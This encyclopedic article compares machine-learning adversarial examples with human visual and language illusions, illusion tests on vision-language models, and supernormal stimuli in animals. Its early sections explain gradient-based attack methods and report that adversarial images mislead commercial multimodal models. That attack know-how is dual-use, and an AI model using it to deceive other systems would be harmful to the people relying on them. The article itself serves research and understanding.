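# Adversarial vulnerability in humans and the analogy to machine learning

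## What an adversarial example is, and what would count as one for a person

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system give a wrong answer. The term comes from machine learning, where the standard example is a photograph whose pixel values have been changed very slightly. A person sees the same picture as before, but a program that classifies images gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Engineers study such inputs because attackers could use them and because they show how differently a program and a person may reach an answer. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since asked whether people have adversarial examples too. In a loose sense they do, since illusions and swindlers fool people. Whether the similarity extends further depends on how the machine examples work and on what counts as a wrong answer for a person.

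### The discovery

These programs are neural networks. An image network takes in a list of pixel values, passes it through many layers of simple arithmetic and returns a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic, until the scores match the labels that people gave to a large set of pictures.

By 2013 such networks led the field in recognizing objects. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, then looked for the smallest change that would give a picture a label of their own choosing. For a picture x, a network f and a wrong label t, they sought the perturbation r (the change added to the picture) that solves

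minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t,

with every value of x + r kept inside the normal pixel range. Here ‖r‖₂ is the overall length of the change. In their best-known demonstration, pictures of quite different things all came out as "ostrich", after changes that averaged 0.0065 of the pixel range, or about 1.7 of 255 brightness levels. The same altered pictures often misled other networks, including networks with a different design or different training pictures.

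Attacks on machine learning programs began before 2013. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, cites an earlier case study on a spam filter. The new finding in 2013 was that an attacker needed to change the input only slightly.

### How an attacker finds the change

Attackers usually use the gradient to make an adversarial example. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's error (its "loss") would rise if that value rose a little. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.

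Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. They moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. With ε at about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, a network that had correctly labelled a panda labelled it a gibbon.

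They explain this with simple arithmetic. If part of the network adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, an attacker can shift every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. All the shifts then push the sum the same way, moving it by εmn. In a picture with 150,000 values, changes far too small to notice add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, noise typically moves the sum by only about εm√n, which for such a picture is nearly 400 times less. Adversarial examples therefore differ from blurred or grainy pictures because the damage comes almost entirely from the direction of the change rather than its size.

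Later attacks take many small steps. The attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from a random point near the picture, follows the gradient a short way, brings the result back inside the permitted range of changes, and repeats. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, is still the field's standard method.

An untargeted attack aims to cause any error, so it raises the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, so it lowers the loss on that answer. Targeted attacks are harder but provide better evidence, because almost any damage to a picture will cause some errors, while a change that reliably gets pictures of cats labeled "computer" must contain something related to computers.

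### Measuring the size of a change

Every attack of this kind works within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, which researchers measure with either the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8 levels lets the attacker alter every value in the picture by up to 8. The L2 norm is the overall length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

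The two are easy to convert if every value changes by the same amount. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value runs from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale this range to 0 to 1 for the L2 norm. Changing every value by k levels then gives an L2 norm of (k / 255) × √150,528, or about 388k / 255.

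| Change to every value (of 255 levels) | L2 length, 224 by 224 colour picture |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3.0 |
| 8 | about 12 |
| 16 | about 24 |
| 32 | about 49 |

Conversely, an L2 budget of 30 amounts to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels per value. The change need not be spread evenly. A budget of 3.0 would also allow switching nine values from zero to full brightness and leaving the other 150,519 unchanged. For the same change per value, the L2 length also grows with the size of the picture. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a length of only 1.7 on the 32 by 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a widely used test set with ten categories.

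### Access to the target, and training against attack

An attacker needs a network's weights to compute its gradients. An attack that uses full knowledge of the target's internals is called a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead designs the picture on one network and tries it on another whose internals are unknown. A brain has no downloadable weights, so an attack computed from gradients can reach a person only by transfer.

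The main defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout its training and making it learn the right label for the attacked pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or worse. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, a problem with one player inside another:

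minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization searches the permitted changes S for the δ that does the most harm, and the outer minimization finds weights θ that keep that worst harm small. Researchers call a network trained in this or a similar way a robust model, and one trained without such protection a standard model. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, one design scored 95.2% on them after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

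The same experiments show that a failed attack is weak evidence of immunity, which matters for testing people because the strongest kind of attack, a white-box attack, is not available for them. With a budget of 8 levels, the strongest white-box attack cut the robust network's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%. A transfer attack designed on a separately trained robust copy cut it to 64.2%, and one designed on a standard copy cut it only to 86.0%. An investigator with only the standard copy would have wrongly judged the network almost immune. Researchers have overestimated their own defences in a related way. Wiyatno and colleagues recount how several defences that appeared at a leading conference in 2018 had merely hidden or scrambled the gradient, a fault known as gradient masking, and were soon defeated by attacks that worked around it.

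The problem is still unsolved in commercial systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested in August 2026. In 66.7% of attempts on average, changes of at most 16 levels led the models to give a description the attacker had chosen. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that attack methods about a decade old are enough to mislead production models about who or what a picture shows.

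### Predictive features that people ignore

The way many small changes add up explains how an attack can succeed, but not what the network is responding to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that it responds to real patterns that help predict the correct label. They define a feature as any quantity computed from the picture. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that f goes together with the correct label on average. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each picture. They argued that many features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns these features as well as the ones people look at, such as ears and tails.

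Their main experiment tests this directly. They took CIFAR-10 pictures, chose a wrong label for each, added a small perturbation that made a standard network give that label, and stored the picture under it. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. A new network trained only on this collection scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of one network, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. In a harder version, every picture of a given category got the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently matched with the wrong category. The new network still scored 43.7%, against 95.3% for normal training.

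This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar pictures learn similar fragile features, so a change that flips those features in one network also flips them in another. If this were the only cause of transfer, adversarial examples should not transfer to people, who do not appear to use these features.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples can have other causes, and that another researcher had built some that exploit no useful feature. The features networks use and those people use may also be less distinct than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are only artefacts of a dataset from fragile features that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with patterns people recognize. An attack on the entangled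 features might well affect people too, but more weakly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, leaves open whether people miss the fragile features because their eyesight is too coarse or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture.

Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". A network that relies on a real statistical regularity is making a mistake only by the standard of what people see. That standard can be used as long as the system being tested is a machine.

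### When the system is a person

Many definitions of an adversarial example rely on a human viewer. For Wiyatno and colleagues, an adversarial example makes a model err "despite resembling a valid input to a human". This sort of wording fails for people in two ways. If the right answer is whatever people say, people cannot give a wrong one, so no input can be adversarial for them. And if the change has to be invisible, it cannot alter what a person sees, because any change that did would be visible.

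*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports the first careful test of adversarial examples on human viewers. It defines an input as adversarial if someone designed it to cause a mistake, even if the alteration is visible. The alterations in the test, of up to 32 intensity levels per pixel, were large enough to notice on the screen. An answer counted as a mistake if it differed from the label that people give to the original picture, so a person who glimpsed an altered picture of a cat for a fraction of a second and said "dog" had made an error.

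The repair works only if the change is too small to turn the picture into a picture of something else. Elsayed and colleagues checked this with viewers who had no time limit, and who generally still saw the cat. Unhurried viewers can serve as judges in a test of people in a hurry, but not in a test of unhurried viewers themselves. If someone studies an altered cat for a minute and still says "dog", the labels alone cannot settle whether the person is mistaken or the picture now shows a dog. Elsayed and colleagues concede that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labelling. The same difficulty arises whenever an alteration may have changed an image's true class.

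Mistakes are often easier to define outside picture labelling, because there is a standard independent of people's judgments. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of whether a number is prime, which does not depend on anyone's opinion and which people in a hurry would probably guess badly. Similarly, a ruler settles which of two lines is longer, and a bank statement settles whether an investment scheme paid out. Mistakes are harder to define in moral and political judgments, where people disagree about what the independent standard is or whether there is one.

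### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"People have adversarial examples too" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

It can mean that people make mistakes. One well-documented illusion is enough to show that, and nobody disputes it.

Saying that people are vulnerable to adversarial examples can mean that an adversary can steer their mistakes. A high error rate is not enough to show this, since fog and fatigue also cause errors. The experimenter has to show that people make the error the adversary intended, and make it more often than they do after an equally large change that was not designed to cause that error. Whether people are vulnerable in this sense may depend on the domain and on how much time they have.

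Or it can mean that almost any input lies close to one that causes an error. The 2013 discovery was striking because Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie near virtually every test picture, even though chance hardly ever produces one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for networks with random weights that use the convolutional design, the classic one for images. For any given input, a single gradient step flips the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of the number of values. With 150,528 values, that is the picture's length divided by 388, times a constant that depends on the network's design. No attack could succeed with a much smaller change. The theorem holds for untrained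 networks of fixed depth, under some conditions on their layers, so it does not by itself explain why trained ones fail.

No one has shown that people would misperceive some slightly changed version of most ordinary inputs. Showing this would require searching the small changes around each input, which nobody can do without the brain's gradients. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures by up to 32 levels per pixel, and viewers who were not rushed generally still identified them correctly. This result is equally consistent with a visual system that has no such errors nearby and with one whose errors lie in directions that artificial networks do not help to find.

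## Illusions of sight and of language, from the nineteenth century to today's models

Visual illusions are early evidence that one person can predict other people's mistakes and produce them at will. Several of the best-known date from the second half of the nineteenth century, including the figure that Franz Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It contains two lines of equal length, the first with an ordinary arrowhead at each end and the second with arrowheads that point inwards, so that their fins spread out beyond the line. The second line looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both.

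A more recent example is the checker shadow, by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, in which a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. A pale square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are exactly the same grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter.

### Seeing as inference

The usual explanation goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, a physicist and physiologist who argued in the 1860s that seeing involves "unconscious inference". Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, give the example of a circle tilted away from the viewer, which can cast the same image on the retina as an ellipse that faces the viewer. The image alone does not determine which shape is there, so the visual system has to rely on assumptions about what the world usually contains.

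The checker shadow illusion relies on the assumption that shadows darken whatever they fall on. A square that sends this much light to the eye from inside a shadow must have a pale surface. That conclusion would be right on a real checkerboard, but it is wrong here because the viewer is looking at a flat picture. Wiyatno and colleagues mention a similar explanation of the Müller-Lyer figure, in which people who live among rectangular buildings learn to expect box-like shapes. Spreading fins then suggest the far corner of a room, and a line that is farther away must be longer to cast the same image. This explanation is less well established than the first, and researchers have long argued about how much culture affects the illusion.

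### Why faint patterns look slow

The modern form of Helmholtz's idea uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining evidence with expectation. The probability of a state of the world, given an image, is proportional to the prior (how probable that state was beforehand) times the likelihood (how probable the image would be in that state). Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, used the rule to explain illusions that had seemed to be quirks of the brain. In one, two striped patterns drift at the same speed, but the fainter, lower-contrast pattern looks slower.

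Their model assumes that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow movement is more common than fast movement. For a pattern moving along a single line, call the true speed v₀ and a candidate speed v. Let g be the brightness gradient, meaning how steeply brightness changes from one point to the next. As the pattern passes, the brightness at a fixed point changes at a rate proportional to g·v₀, whereas the candidate speed predicts g·v. The likelihood of v falls as these two rates move apart, and it falls more gently if the noise σ is large. The prior falls as v moves away from zero, over a range set by its spread σₚ. Multiplying the two gives

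P(v, given the image) ∝ exp(−v² / 2σₚ²) · exp(−g²(v − v₀)² / 2σ²).

The best guess, v*, is the speed at which this product peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

v* = v₀ · g² / (g² + σ²/σₚ²).

With a gradient of 1, a prior of spread 1 and noise of 0.5, the perceived speed is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8 of the true speed. If the noise rises to 1, the perceived speed falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5 of the true speed. The noisier the measurement, the more the estimate depends on the expectation that things move slowly.

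Lower contrast reduces g, because a faint pattern has shallow gradients. If the noise stays at 0.5 and the contrast halves, g falls to 0.5 and the perceived speed is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), again 0.5 of the true speed. Halving the contrast therefore reduces the perceived speed as much as doubling the noise does.

The model also predicts errors of direction. A thin rhombus that moves horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move more or less horizontally at both. Weiss and colleagues reproduced these results with one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to σₚ. They varied this ratio over a hundredfold range, and the qualitative predictions stayed the same.

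They had no direct evidence that the visual system holds this prior, and Geisler and Kersten describe its exact shape as an educated guess. The simple version of the model also gets wrong exactly how perceived speed depends on contrast, although it fits better after a correction for how the eye registers contrast. A theorist free to choose the assumptions could make almost any illusion look rational, so the strongest point in the model's favour is that one assumption about speed accounts for several illusions.

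A model that predicts the direction of an error and the change that will produce it can also be used to cause that error deliberately. Such errors also happen by accident. Weiss and colleagues suggest that drivers may speed up in fog because low contrast makes their own movement look slower.

### Whether illusions are adversarial examples

The Müller-Lyer figure qualifies as an adversarial example under the broad definition, which allows visible changes, because a ruler can confirm that the two lines are equal. The fins make one line look longer, and swapping them between the lines makes the other look longer instead. The illusion also persists with unlimited viewing time, whereas the errors that Elsayed and colleagues produced generally did not.

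Wiyatno and colleagues argue that illusions and machine adversarial examples both arise when an input falls outside the range of natural inputs, where mechanisms that normally improve accuracy lead to errors. Researchers also use both to probe systems whose workings they cannot read directly.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reject the comparison and list human adversarial vulnerability among the "myths" of their field. They apply the strict definition from machine learning, which requires that an attacker be able to turn any picture into any chosen wrong category with a tiny change. They made a standard network label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 of 255 levels. They conjecture that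 no change of this size would make a person see a crocodile.

Known illusions fail this test because each depends on a special configuration. Müller-Lyer's fins change the apparent length of a line, but an attacker couldn't use them to make bananas look like a crocodile. The fins are also a large change to the picture. If the figure fills a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and each of its eight fins is 20 pixels long and 2 wide, drawing the fins switches 960 colour values from white to black. Each changes by the full 255 levels, about a hundred times the limit in the banana example. The L2 length of the whole change is about 31, the same as changing every value in the picture by about 20 levels.

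The objection is strong for line drawings but weaker for motion. Moving patterns generally look slower at lower contrast, so this illusion does not depend on a particular figure. An attacker could still do little with it, because the error always goes in the same direction and the loss of contrast is visible.

Part of the dispute is therefore about which definition to use. Illusions show that a designer can steer people into a chosen error, even when they have plenty of time and have been told the truth. They provide no evidence that small changes to ordinary pictures would cause errors, and Wichmann and Geirhos are right that people often cite them as if they did. The crocodile conjecture remains unproved, as its authors acknowledge. They say a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile" could refute it, with the picture in central vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and the same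 1% limit.

### Readers who know the answer and miss the error

Language has illusions too. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson reported the first experiments on this in 1981. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates their results and those of the next twenty years. In the first experiment, participants saw each question on a computer for five seconds, and the experimenters checked that participants knew the relevant facts. Participants missed the false name 52.3% of the time. The rate was 26.5% when people judged similar material, written as statements in a printed booklet, true or false.

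The first figure comes from only four trick questions. The gap between the two figures may also exaggerate the effect of asking a question, because a third experiment used questions in a booklet and produced a figure of 35.8%. Later studies changed one thing at a time, and several are more informative about the cause.

| What the experimenters compared | Missed the error in the first case | Missed it in the second |
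|---|---|---|
| False word closely or loosely related to the right one (Dutch, 1990) | 29% | 16% |
| False word in the background or in an "It was ..." phrase (French, 1988) | 34.1% | 9.2% |
| Relevant facts not studied or studied just beforehand (English, 1991) | 35% | 31% |
| Instructions balanced between speed and accuracy or stressing accuracy (Dutch, 1997) | 32.9% | 18.3% |

People who had just studied the facts missed almost as many of these errors, so ignorance does not explain them. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, likewise found that people who overlooked false names later showed that they knew the right ones. Politeness does not explain the errors either, because readers who noticed an error and politely ignored it should find it easy to report when asked. In the English experiments of 1991, people asked to catch such errors were slower and less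 accurate than people who only had to answer the gist of the question. People still missed about a quarter to a third of the errors when a computer showed the questions one word at a time, so they were not simply skipping the name.

More likely, readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept a close enough match. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God. The answer "two" depends on the animals and the Ark, so readers can give it without checking the name closely. In a 1993 experiment in Büttner's table, participants had to say where the survivors of an accident should be buried. In one version, 80% noticed the problem when the accident was a bicycle crash and 26% when it was a plane crash, presumably because plane crashes bring deaths to mind. When another version referred to "the surviving dead", only 23% noticed.

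Psycholinguists call this the "good-enough" account of comprehension. People put in only as much effort as their purpose requires, and they sometimes get the meaning wrong. Garden-path sentences are another standard example. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", most readers first assume that Anna is dressing the baby, then have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "played". Even after working out the right structure, readers often still believe that Anna dressed the baby. Adding a single character, a comma after "dressed", prevents the mistake, but only sentences with this structure are vulnerable in this way.

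In the comparative illusion, a sentence with no coherent meaning seems acceptable. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one asks what it compares. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, asked 494 people to rate the naturalness of such sentences. Those ending in "than I have" scored about as well as meaningful control sentences such as "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". The controls were rather awkward, so this comparison slightly overstates the illusion. Changing the ending to "than the teacher has" greatly weakened the illusion.

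Their explanation has the same form as the one for motion. A listener knows that speakers make slips and that noise garbles words, so the best guess at the intended sentence weighs two things:

P(intended, given heard) ∝ P(intended) · P(heard, given intended).

To test this, Zhang and colleagues had 199 people repair the sentences with as few edits as possible. About 80% of the repairs gave a plausible meaning, and at least half made the sentence compare how often people had been somewhere. The fewer edits a faulty sentence needed, the more natural it had sounded (the number of edits and the loss of naturalness had a correlation of 0.49). This account of what a sensible listener should conclude from noisy speech is compatible with the good-enough account, which describes how people save effort in reaching a conclusion.

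Readers who miss the error in the Moses question are too insensitive to a small change, whereas an image network fooled by an adversarial example is too sensitive to one. Replacing Noah with Moses changes the right answer, but these readers still answer as if the question were about Noah. An adversarial attack changes the network's answer even though the right answer stays the same.

### Illusions shown to vision-language models

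Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, make visual errors of this insensitive kind. Testing them is difficult because their training data includes famous illusions along with explanations of them. A model that calls one Müller-Lyer line longer may be processing the picture much as people do or repeating what people write about the figure.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, separated the two possibilities by altering ten well-known illusions so that they no longer deceived anyone. For instance, the lines that usually look unequal really were unequal, and the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models among the eight tested, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with the words "In the following visual illusion". They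 also found illusions in some of the plain control pictures. People have no trouble with the altered pictures, so the models' error here is different from the human one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured the effect with 27 illusions and 15 models. They asked two opposite questions about each picture ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and gave credit only if both answers were right. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions, better than a person who trusts appearances would. It scored 4.45% when they altered the pictures to reverse the right answer, a change obvious to people.

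Poor vision accounts for some of that collapse. The same alterations, made to figures without the misleading surroundings, cut GPT-5's score from 96.55% to 52.24%. The drop on the illusions was about twice as large (87 points against 44), and a remembered answer can explain only the extra loss. Other models failed for other reasons. In the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the drop on illusions was only about an eighth of the drop on the plain figures, which Sun and colleagues attribute to weak visual processing.

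Their test rewarded the physically correct answer, so it could not show whether models report the same appearances as people. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asked about both the physical facts and the appearances. The study used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the parts that cause the illusion, and others left those parts out. Two recent Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 460,800 one-word answers.

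When asked which line is *actually* longer, or the equivalent question for other figures, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. It did give illusory answers when asked which line *looks* longer, even if the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal. In that condition, with step-by-step reasoning on, 85% of the answers that named a side named the one people are known to pick. Always answering "top" would have matched people's choice only 50% of the time, because reversing the fins moves the illusion to the other line.

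By this measure and a similar one for yes-or-no questions, 16 of the 25 illusions affected Sonnet's answers, including the Müller-Lyer figure and the checker shadow. In these cases, Sonnet's answers contained the same error that people report. The Jastrow figure, in which two identical curved shapes appear to differ in size, did not reliably sway either model's answers once the prompt had stated the truth.

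A third group shows that Ullman's finding still held in October 2026, when Watanabe ran the tests. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When the notches are turned outwards, people see no triangle, but both models reported one in at least 90% of trials. Three other figures gave similar results.

Watanabe notes that the models may make even the shared errors either because they process the drawings somewhat as people do or because they have learned how people describe such drawings. The study had no human participants for comparison. It also tested sensitivity to real differences only on plain figures, where Sonnet detected differences of 10% almost every time, so it does not show whether these newer models would still overlook a real difference inside a familiar illusion, as GPT-5 did.

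### Trick questions put to language models

There is less evidence about Moses-type questions. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, including new Moses-type questions such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" Human-like errors appeared as the models developed, then disappeared in GPT-4.

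The weakness behind the Moses illusion may have lasted longer. Linguists say that a question has a false presupposition when it takes something false for granted, and the Moses question is the most famous example. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that language models still had trouble with such questions in tests that used real politicians. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, still lists the Moses illusion among the human biases with clear parallels in language models. A correct answer to the original Moses question is weak evidence that a model lacks the weakness, because the question appears in decades of published research that the model may have been trained on.

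*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subject had still received little study in language models by October 2026. It uses the psychologists' term "semantic illusion" more broadly, for a confident wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly in some other wording with the same meaning. The open models Gemma and Llama answered the typical question of this kind correctly in only about one of every six or eight rewordings. Like people who know about Noah, the models have the fact but fail to use it. These questions contain no planted falsehood, however, so the wrong answers show unreliable memory, not an error that someone induced.

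Comparative illusions seem to affect language models less than they affect people, although the evidence comes from old models. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) concluded that illusions of grammar tricked models more easily than illusions of meaning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) cites earlier work on comparative illusions in which BERT and RoBERTa, which take in the whole sentence at once, resembled human readers, but GPT-2 and GPT-3, which work from left to right like today's chatbots, did not.

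Longer passages provide a clearer case of a shared error. In a "coherence illusion", a reader thinks a short story makes sense when it does not. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested ten language models on Dutch passages from three experiments with human readers and found evidence of the same illusion. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still recover information about whether a passage was coherent, even though the models predicted the text as if the story made sense.

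## Exaggerated signals, mimicry and arms races in animals, from the 1930s

Designed stimuli can mislead other animals as well as people. Since the 1930s, biologists have built objects that birds prefer to the real thing, and other species were exploiting similar weaknesses long before that. Unlike the evidence from illusions, the animal evidence also covers what happens when deceivers and their victims adapt to each other over many generations.

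### Giant eggs and a striped rod

In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus reported that ringed plovers preferred to sit on white eggs with black spots rather than their own eggs, which are pale brown with darker spots. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, described how an oystercatcher, given a choice between its own egg and an artificial one several times larger, tried to sit on the larger egg, although it could hardly get on top of it. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated artificial signal that an animal responds to more strongly than to the natural one.

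*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) lists similar findings on the eggs of herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers. Studies of mate choice have also found that female widowbirds prefer males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, and that female least auklets prefer males with a crest, which males of their species naturally lack.

Tinbergen's best-known experiments concern herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill to make the parent regurgitate food. His team showed newly hatched chicks model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. In 1950 he and Perdeck reported that a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip drew the most pecks, though it hardly resembled a gull.

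Both Tinbergen and the textbooks simplified part of this work. In his original data, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Carel ten Cate of Leiden University compared the successive accounts and found that many small changes had added up to a large one, as John Whitfield reported in *Nature* in 2009. The original design had shown the red spot more often than the other colours, which gave the chicks more chances to tire of it. When ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated that design in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), the chicks again pecked more at black. When they showed each colour equally often, the chicks tended to prefer red, as Tinbergen had concluded.

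The result with the rod has held up better. Ross-Smith tested a closely related species, the lesser black-backed gull, using chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. On average, 31 chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds and a cardboard head in profile 17.1 times. Another 22 chicks saw heads that each had one feature of the rod.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the plain head |
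|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 | |
| Thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Long bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Striped rod | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11, close to the rod's gain of 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues explained attacks on neural networks by a similar kind of addition, although their attack adds up some 150,000 invisible changes rather than four obvious ones. The rod's gain was much smaller in a further test, where most of the models had at least three of its features. The plain head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, too small a difference to be reliable. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of exciting models had made the chicks peck more in general.

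Nobody has settled why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick first sees the bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin, but a model of the bill from below drew no more pecks than one in profile. The rod's white stripes, which no gull has on its bill, had the strongest effect. Ross-Smith found some evidence that the stripes remind chicks of food, such as the reddish, segmented worms that parents bring them, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the nervous system works. On that second view, natural selection shaped how chicks respond to the things their ancestors met, while their response to anything else is a matter of chance. An odd preference can then stay hidden until someone presents an object that triggers it. Biologists were studying such hidden preferences in simple artificial neural networks in 1993, twenty years before Szegedy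 and colleagues found adversarial examples in large ones.

### Peak shift

Training can produce a preference for exaggeration within an animal's lifetime. In 1959 Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of 550 nanometres but not at 555. They later pecked most at around 540, a wavelength they had never been rewarded for pecking. Psychologists call this peak shift.

The usual explanation, which the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, needs only two curves. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded one at −1. Reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest at 0 and spreads to similar stimuli in a bell curve. Lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way around −1. If both curves have a width (standard deviation) of 1 and the second is half as high, the animal's response to a stimulus s is

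R(s) = exp(−s²/2) − ½ · exp(−(s + 1)²/2).

At 0 the first curve is at its flat top, so a small step in either direction costs almost nothing. The inhibition is still changing steeply there, and a step away from −1 reduces it. The response therefore rises beyond the rewarded stimulus until the two slopes cancel, which happens where

s = ½ · (s + 1) · exp(−s − ½).

The solution is s ≈ 0.29, where the response peaks at 0.74, compared with 0.70 at the rewarded stimulus and 0.54 at s = 1. A moderate exaggeration therefore produces a stronger response than the rewarded stimulus, but a large one produces a weaker response. The shift grows to 0.54 units if the inhibitory curve is as high as the excitatory curve, and shrinks to 0.11 if the unrewarded stimulus is two units away. An animal that has to make a fine distinction is therefore more easily drawn to stimuli beyond the rewarded one.

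An attacker who started at the rewarded stimulus and followed the gradient of R would move in the same direction, away from the alternative that the animal has learned to avoid. Attacks on image classifiers also use what the network has learned about telling one label from another. But R soon peaks, whereas a score that is a weighted sum of pixel values keeps rising as long as the attacker keeps moving in that direction. Some animal preferences also keep getting stronger over the range that experimenters have tested, and Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call them "open-ended".

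Peak shift is also weaker than an adversarial attack because the pigeon only responds a little more to something that closely resembles the right stimulus, and does not mistake one kind of thing for another. The oystercatcher on the giant egg does make a real error, but the change that causes it is enormous.

### Deceivers that evolved

Natural deceivers have no access to their victims' gradients either. They vary, and the ones that fool more victims leave more offspring. Over many generations, this works as a trial-and-error search on the real target and can produce very effective signals. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews the case of the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The begging calls of one cuckoo chick stimulate reed warblers as much as the calls of a whole brood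 of their own.

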